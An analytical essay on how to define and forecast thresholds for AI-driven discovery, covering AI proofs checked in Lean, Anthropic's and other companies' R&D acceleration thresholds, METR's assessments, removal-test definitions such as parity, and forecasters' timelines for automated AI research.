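In mathematics, a program can check proofs, so agents can try thousands of arguments and discard those that fail without taking up anyone's time. When an agent succeeds, other people can confirm the result quickly. Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean community needed about a day to check 17 million lines that nobody had read.

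On 20 November, in the same week, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Another mathematician had already been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. AI may therefore speed up checking even where there is no formal proof, but a list of suspected errors is much less conclusive than a kernel's check of a formal proof.

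Checking by machine has limits even in mathematics. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines the use of AI to translate written proofs into Lean. Lean's kernel checks only the translation, which may differ from the original. The paper finds that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof about fluids, so the check gives no assurance about the written proof. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem covers every possible text, so mathematicians can still carefully compare one translation with one paper. The Riemann proof avoids the difficulty because it has no written version, so people only have to understand its short statement in Mathlib.

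The Nobel Prizes in science are for physics, chemistry and medicine, where no program can check whether a discovery is right. Testing a new theory of ageing might take years of experiments, and the results might be ambiguous. Rodriques expects AI's first prizeworthy discovery to come in materials science or in diseases such as Alzheimer's because the needs there are so great, but each attempt in these fields is slow. Success in mathematics is good evidence that AI can find deep and original arguments, but much weaker evidence that it can run a research programme in biology. A forecaster interested in science as a whole should therefore choose a threshold discovery that needs an experiment.

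### If nobody understands the result

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that AI has not really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible proof, which shows people why the theorem is true and gives them ideas they can use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first grasping the main ideas, so the two usually came together. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. They think a solution requires both, and that OpenAI has so far given mathematicians only an answer.

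Understanding comes in degrees, however. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results that mathematicians announced on 20 November by how well people have "digested" them. The first, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, is a readable proof that the Euler equations, a simpler model of a fluid, can break down without any outside force. The second, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, extends OpenAI's result, which had relied on an outside force, to a fluid with none. Its general strategy is clear, but the paper needs more work. The third, a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, is the least digested. Tao's first impression is that it uses the full power of several advanced areas of modern number theory, and he expects people to need some time to digest it.

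*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes a hypothetical oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it arrived at its predictions. The paper adopts a criterion for understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. For example, an engineer who understands bridges can see that a longer span will sag more before working out by how much.

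Krenn's research in quantum optics shows that people can sometimes come to understand a program's discovery later. His programs designed experiments that no physicist had thought of, and it usually took weeks to work out why a design worked. He and his colleagues then built Theseus, a program that represents each design as a simplified graph. With these graphs, the physicists could often see at once why a design worked, and in one case they extended the idea to a more general kind of quantum entanglement. The shorter Riemann proof may be a similar step towards human understanding, but it is still 76,000 lines of code, far more than a person can hold in mind.

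No person yet understands the Riemann proof by de Regt and Dieks's criterion. But the criterion does not mention people, so Claude might satisfy it. Krenn and Champion suggest a variation on the Turing test that checks for understanding through teaching, but they admit it would not work on a large scale. If Claude could explain the proof so well that number theorists began to predict what else the proof's methods would prove, it would be hard to deny that Claude understood the proof.

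Whether a result that nobody understands should count depends on what the threshold is for. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis would establish all of them. That would be real progress even if nobody understood the proof, but people could not apply any new methods in it until they understood them. A threshold meant to detect AI that can make discoveries should therefore count the proof, while one meant to detect faster progress by human mathematicians should depend on what they do with it. The distinction would matter less if AI systems also did most of the later research, since they could build on the proof directly.

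### The Millennium Prize question

A year before these results, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and the median answers were 10%, 20% and 60%, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The 58 superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers.

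The experts' forecasts varied widely around the medians. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

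Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis's January 2025 statement that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. They also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can verify the answers. Many expected ordinary improvements to language models to be enough, especially when combined with Lean and human collaborators.

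Those who gave low probabilities replied that a gifted student can solve an Olympiad problem in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a mathematician for an entire career. They thought a Millennium problem would require new concepts, which they doubted language models could produce. Some noted that AI at the time could solve fewer than 10% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics. They also noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years.

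The optimists were right about the mathematics. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed ten weeks later. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although a rival company was first.

The question has not resolved, because its rules add conditions that have nothing to do with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five experts in the field would also have to agree that its contribution was original, important and "likely could not have been produced without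 the AI".

Claude's part in the Riemann proof would probably satisfy those experts. But even if OpenAI's paper had appeared in a qualifying journal on the day of its release, the two years would not end until September 2028, so AI will miss the 2027 deadline and may miss the 2030 one. The institute took seven years to decide on the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would push its decision on Navier–Stokes to 2033. The Riemann proof may take longer, since nobody has yet written a publishable paper on it.

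Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Other forecasters may have predicted when AI would find a proof rather than when the institute would award a prize. An expert who gave 1% for 2027 because AI could not do creative mathematics will score better than one who gave 50% because AI was about to solve Navier–Stokes, even though the second expert was right about AI. To measure what AI can do, the question could have asked when a proof would first pass independent checks, which for the Riemann hypothesis was 21 November 2026.

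## Thresholds defined by the pace of progress

A threshold can also specify how fast a field must progress, so many modest improvements can count as much as one famous discovery. The most detailed thresholds of this kind come from AI companies' safety policies and apply only to AI research. Targets for other fields are much less precise.

In principle, the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. The policy explains that AI research suits the strengths of current AI systems and is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could also bring forward the dangers in all the other fields.

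### Anthropic's threshold

There are two ways to reach Anthropic's threshold. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Alternatively, AI progress could show "dramatic acceleration", which has four conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI in the research.
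2. That pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
3. The automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
4. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. Because annual gains in AI multiply, this squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, a company normally trains with three times as much computing power each year and uses it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the annual gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

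The wording has changed twice since February 2026, when the test in version 3.0 was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that this meant the rate of progress and dropped the reference to 2018–2024. Version 3.4, in July, added the second condition.

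### Why doubling productivity is not enough

Suppose AI lets every researcher at the company in Anthropic's example do two days' thinking and coding in one. The researchers still need computing power to test their ideas, and its growth has not sped up. If labour and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in Davidson and Houlden's economic model, doubling the labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.4. The annual gain from algorithms then rises from 3 to about 4.7, and the total gain from 9 to about 14, far below the 81 that would result if progress were twice as fast. AI progress is only about 1.2 times faster.

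| Productivity of researchers | Pace of algorithmic progress | Total gain in a year | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help from AI) | 1 | 9-fold | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14-fold | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 27-fold | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 81-fold | 2 |

On these assumptions, researchers would have to become nine times as productive to double the pace of AI progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets four to nine times from a similar calculation, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and each further one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. The agreement between these last two figures is suggestive, but Cotra's is very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

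Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, not to hiring ten times as many people.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. This threshold measures productivity, so a model could reach it even if AI progress sped up only modestly.

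OpenAI's "Critical" level can be met in two ways. The first is an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists. The second is for OpenAI to make an improvement as large as the one between its models o1 and o3 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. This is a fivefold acceleration, whereas Anthropic's threshold is twofold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets separate thresholds for automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation threshold if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A model could therefore reach the acceleration threshold while people still do essential parts of the research.

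Anthropic has declared its threshold met. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the declaration through successive drafts of the company's stock-market prospectus. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had published a safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research.

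According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of them by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set for itself that is not a level in its safety framework.

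Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to adopting them on its own. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match.

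### A forecast of threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot study of whether automated AI research would speed up AI progress at least threefold. They chose effective compute as their single measure of progress because it covers both larger computers and better methods.

Effective compute measures progress from an older model to a newer one by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. The calculation assumes that the older model's developers have about three months to adapt their methods to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice as much computing power, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. Anthropic's ninefold example is calculated the same way.

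Deciding when two very different models perform equally well is difficult. Researchers have often compared how well models predict text, but this misses improvements from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason. No single benchmark covers both weak and strong models either. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the models' relative economic value. Using a panel makes the definition more meaningful but harder to apply, because another panel might judge differently.

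The study asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, meeting this threshold would require growth of 9³, or 729-fold, a year, which is much higher than Anthropic's threshold of 81-fold. The study's threshold was easier to meet in another respect, because the acceleration could have any cause, including a sudden rise in spending on computers.

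Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters took part. Five of the experts had a postgraduate degree in a relevant field or research experience in machine learning, and all had some experience forecasting AI trends. The participants also gave probabilities assuming that AI had already passed certain tests.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
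| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement. The medians came much closer together, but only because the superforecasters raised theirs. The experts' median hardly moved, which is odd if success on such projects is strong evidence of a coming acceleration. The group had eight people, so one or two changing their minds could explain it, and METR describes some of the medians as fragile.

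Both the study's experts and the superforecasters thought they would learn little from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, since many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027. They disagreed more about what to expect if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the study's own experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

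The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes. Defining a precise threshold for the pace of AI research therefore does little to resolve disagreement about what would happen after it was crossed.

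### What would have happened without AI?

Anthropic's first condition depends on an estimate of progress without AI. The second adds a comparison with the past, for which there are records.

In the autumn of 2026, METR compared Anthropic's recent pace of progress with its earlier pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

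Comparing the current pace only with the past is a poor way to estimate AI's contribution, though. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The acceleration factor relative to no AI is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, which falls short of Anthropic's first condition. The ends of METR's confidence interval give factors of about 1.4 and 2.1.

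| Case | Past pace | Present pace without AI | Present pace with AI | Factor relative to the past | Factor relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The company buys far more computing power | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| METR's rough estimates | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Both conditions hold | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. That conclusion is reasonable if the condition about causes only requires AI to explain a substantial part of the doubling, but less certain if the pace must also be double what it would have been without AI. However, Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, so the past pace may include some help from AI. Correcting for any such help would raise the factor.

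The first case in the table prompted the July revision. Version 3.1 compared progress only with what Anthropic would expect without AI, so AI that merely prevented a slowdown could have met the threshold. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing AI improvement and a steady pace may not accelerate. This makes sense for a safety policy, but as a definition of research-accelerating AI it would exclude a system responsible for half of a field's progress if the field's overall pace had not increased.

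### Growth in computing power

A company can double its pace of progress without help from AI. In Anthropic's example, if computing power grew 27-fold in a year instead of threefold, and algorithms improved at their usual threefold rate, the total gain would be 81-fold, equal to two years of progress at the usual ninefold rate. A single unusually large model could also make progress appear to accelerate if the record is short.

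Combining data from several companies can also suggest an acceleration when no single company has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, which did not require either company to grow faster than before. An index that follows the best model from any company could speed up in the same way when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

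Anthropic's conditions address this because they depend on what caused the doubling. In the example of the 27-fold increase, progress would have been just as fast without AI, so the first condition fails. If the company shares its training compute figures, an assessor can also subtract the contribution of compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that unreleased models help distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. The public models alone could fit a jump at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

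METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The lower figure is a good reason not to treat one company's pace as the whole field's.

The effects of computing power and automated research will become harder to separate. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers, which allow more experiments. AI therefore causes some of the growth in computing power, but not by doing research.

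### Finding out too late

Benchmarks show an acceleration only after researchers have finished the work that caused it. METR had a year of data from the faster period, and its confidence interval for the speedup still included values well below 2. If progress doubled, a company would make what used to be two years of progress in the year it takes to collect that much data.

Zinner reports that the first version of Anthropic's prospectus, in October, warned that the company might not identify an acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, Anthropic added that this had already happened. The company has had similar trouble with biological risks. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that laboratory studies of whether a model could help people make dangerous biological agents took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

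The policy counts an acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, and in November the company counted an expected one. A forecast can give earlier warning, but it is harder to check. Anthropic has not published which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Forecasts of this kind can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

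An earlier threshold with milder consequences would help. Anthropic's policy suggests that adding lower or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A company could, for example, begin outside reviews at a factor of 1.3 and reserve its most expensive precautions for a factor of 2. A false alarm at the lower threshold would lead only to outside reviews, so the company could act on weaker evidence.

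### A company that grades itself

Anthropic defines the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of this document was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in the private version. Both versions put the estimate below 2, but the public one did not show how close it was.

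It is hard to say which way a company's interests would bias the result. A company may want to avoid the precautions and criticism that follow crossing a threshold, but one about to sell shares may benefit from telling investors that its research is speeding up. Anthropic made its November declaration in a prospectus, where false statements carry legal risks. Its July changes had made the threshold harder to meet, yet it declared the threshold met four months later. There is no sign that Anthropic made those changes to avoid crossing the threshold.

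Outside review is the main remedy, and it has been useful. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not.

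Review helps the public less when the reviewer can't publish its reasons. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR was able to report these removals, which is better than silence, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

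Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. The November declaration concerned future models and the overall pace of progress, so it is unclear whether any present model counts as highly capable. The policy would be clearer if both this kind of declaration and one about a present model triggered the review.

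Laws could require companies to disclose some of this evidence. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) describe a July 2025 workshop where experts from companies, universities and government discussed automated AI research. They found that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and that a great acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible effects outside. They recommend collecting better data but doubt that it will end the disagreement between people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

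### Biology and engineering

An equivalent threshold for biology would need a measure of progress that means roughly the same thing from year to year. Biologists have no counterpart to the tests that AI developers can repeat on each new model in a few days. In 2022, AlphaFold added more than enough protein structures to cross a threshold based on the number available, but early drug research had not measurably changed.

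New medicines are closer to what people want from biology, but they arrive too late to be a good signal. With schedules as long as rentosertib's, a doubling in the pace of discovery today might not show up in approvals until the late 2030s. A threshold could instead track earlier steps, such as the number of drug candidates that enter trials and the share that succeed at each phase. It would need both, because a company could double the number entering trials by testing worse candidates.

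Such thresholds are easier to define in some areas of engineering, because many technologies have a physical measure of performance that improves at a fairly regular rate. Suppose the energy that a kilogram of battery can store has grown by 5% a year for two decades. Two years of progress in one would then be growth of 10.25% (1.05² = 1.1025). A threshold could require that rate for five years, so that a single lucky discovery would not be enough to meet it, and compare the rate with the one expected from growth in research spending. A threshold for engineering as a whole, not only batteries, would need a collection of such measures and a rule for weighting them.

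One advantage of these fields over AI research is that no single company would be assessing its own progress, because thousands of laboratories and companies produce the results, and regulators and customers test many of them. But it would be harder to find out how much AI each laboratory had used. Anthropic's fourth condition would also have to be dropped or changed, because faster improvement in batteries does not by itself produce better AI for battery research.

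### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the United States government launched the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to build AI systems for science using the national laboratories' data and computers. The department's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year. This target is different from doubling the pace of progress in one year, and it has the same ambiguity that Anthropic removed in version 3.1. Productivity is output divided by input, so it can rise while progress slows. If the government halved research spending and output fell by 20%, productivity would rise by 60%. The word "impact" might be intended to prevent this, but it could mean citations, patents, new products or economic growth, and one of these can rise while another falls.

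How much AI must contribute also depends on how research productivity would have changed without it. If ideas are getting harder to find, productivity might fall by a third over the decade without AI. To double today's level, AI would then have to triple what productivity would otherwise have been. If better instruments would have raised productivity by half anyway, AI would have to multiply that higher baseline by only about 1.3.

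The target serves its main purpose of giving a large programme a direction, but a forecaster could not use it as it stands. Resolution criteria would have to specify the measure of output, the starting year, how to treat spending and an independent body to do the calculation. They would also need a rule for how much of the gain to attribute to AI, since larger laboratories or better management could also meet the target.

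## Thresholds defined by removing the people, and the forecasts that use them

A field can progress twice as fast as before while every project in it still depends on people. A removal test detects that dependence. Its threshold is based on how far output would fall if a laboratory, company or field lost its people, and the test may also compare that drop with the effect of losing the AI.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

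In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra defined three such thresholds in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She starts with farming, where tractors and harvesters have greatly increased what each farmer can produce. If nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to zero, as it would have a thousand years ago. According to Cotra, the same has always been true of every major part of the economy.

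AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can produce any output without people, however little. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess programs have already passed this last threshold. A person working with one can still draw against another program by letting the machine choose every move, but the person adds nothing to the play and still uses resources such as food.

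Let *T* be the output of people and AI together, *P* the output of people without AI, and *A* the output of AI without people. Adequacy means that *A* is greater than zero, and supremacy means that *A* is greater than *T*. Removing the people lowers output by *T* − *A*, and removing the AI lowers it by *T* − *P*. Parity means that removing the AI lowers output more, so *A* is greater than *P*.

Cotra had used a different rule in her predictions for 2026, published in Planned Obsolescence at the start of that year. She counted AI research as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25% (*A* > 0.75*T*). She called the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and later described the rule as somewhat more demanding than parity.

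Suppose the people in a laboratory would produce 40 useful results a year without AI. As the AI improves, the laboratory might pass through these stages:

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold reached | 100 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
| Adequacy | 120 | 6 | 95% | 67% |
| Parity | 200 | 60 | 70% | 80% |
| Under-25% rule | 400 | 320 | 20% | 90% |
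| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 5% gain | 96% |

In the first row, the two losses add up to 160%. Of the 100 results, 40 need only the people and 60 need both the people and the AI. Those 60 are lost if either is removed, so they count towards both losses. In general, the losses add up to 2 − (*P* + *A*)/*T*, which equals 100% only if people and AI neither help nor hinder each other.

The losses can also add up to much less than 100%. If a laboratory has equipment for only 100 results a year, and either the people or the AI could produce 90 alone, removing either one reduces output by 10%. This laboratory satisfies the under-25% rule without having reached parity, so the rule is not always stricter than parity. Conversely, the laboratory in the table reaches parity when it would still lose 70% of its output without people. Parity is a comparison with what people could do unaided, so people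 may still be very valuable when AI reaches it.

If AI speeds up research by a factor of *f* relative to no AI, removing it would reduce the pace of research by 1 − 1/*f*. METR's assessment of Anthropic implies a factor of about 1.7, and therefore a loss of about 41%. To reach parity, Anthropic's AI would have to continue the research without people at more than 59% of the present pace. In early 2026 Cotra expected AI agents at any company to get "catastrophically stuck" within weeks if they had to work alone, although she would not have been totally shocked to learn that they had already reached adequacy.

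Companies are unlikely to settle the matter by experiment. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI that was only just adequate, so the first threshold may pass unnoticed. A forecaster also has to decide which people and which AI to remove. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt defines parity for AI research by comparing two losses at the leading company: firing everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research, and going back to the AI of 2020. The length of the test also matters, because a laboratory that lost its scientists might work through their existing plans for a month before anyone noticed a difference.

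### The superhuman coder

The forecasting project AI 2027 used a threshold called the "superhuman coder", which is defined by number of copies, speed and cost rather than by removing people (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025, *Timelines Forecast*). To meet it, an AI company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The agents must, on average, complete the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 100 engineers would need 3,000 agents, each able to finish in a day what takes its best engineer a month.

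This definition is more concrete than a removal test, since the company could time its agents and add up the cost. But it covers only coding and explicitly excludes choosing which experiments to run, so a company could have a superhuman coder and still make no progress without people. It could also reach parity in AI research with agents that code no faster than its engineers, if the agents were good enough at everything else.

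Forecasters also disagreed about dates, even when they used a precise definition. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a median of 2033. One of their methods extended the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would correspond to tasks of about ten years on METR's tests, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

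In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, moved to a removal test. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with an "Automated Coder" and forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before full automation, not from the new definition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say the Automated Coder arrives when the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding, which applies Cotra's parity to one job.

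To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, forecasters prefer to use a quantity they can measure, which is how many times faster AI makes coding. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated this factor at 2, expected the gain (the factor minus 1) to double every five months, and thought the Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is May 2028. This forecast is no more reliable than the figure of 20, which nobody can check until the threshold has been reached.

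### How the definition moves the date

Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. The clearest evidence comes from forecasters who gave figures for several milestones at once.

At the start of 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would meet the under-25% rule by the end of the year. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every domain, and 2.5% to "self-sufficient" AI, which could maintain and expand itself, including its physical infrastructure, if all humans died.

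In February and March 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. New models had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen AI agents complete software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were easy to check. His probability was 30% for parity and about 26% for a stricter standard, under which firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%. The gap is small, presumably because he expects AI that reaches parity to keep improving quickly.

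Adding physical work made a much larger difference. Greenblatt's median forecast was early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity in everything needed to build AI and win wars, including mining and manufacturing. Cotra's medians were early 2030 for AI research and mid-2032 for AI production, which covers chips, factories and power plants but not war. Measured from March 2026, the wait for the broader milestone is roughly 60% to 75% longer.

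| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 |
| Cotra | Early 2026 | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Parity in AI production and war | Median late 2034 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median November 2027 |
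| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The gap between the median dates forecast for two events can differ from the expected time between them. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, he expects the second milestone to follow in about 1.75 years. The medians are further apart because each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate, which pushes the later median further out.

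New evidence can change a forecast date more than a new definition does. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" in the table is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than use the world's best human researchers without AI. It is harder to reach than the Automated Coder because it covers choosing experiments as well as coding. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027, less than three months after Lifland had forecast the easier milestone for 2030. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

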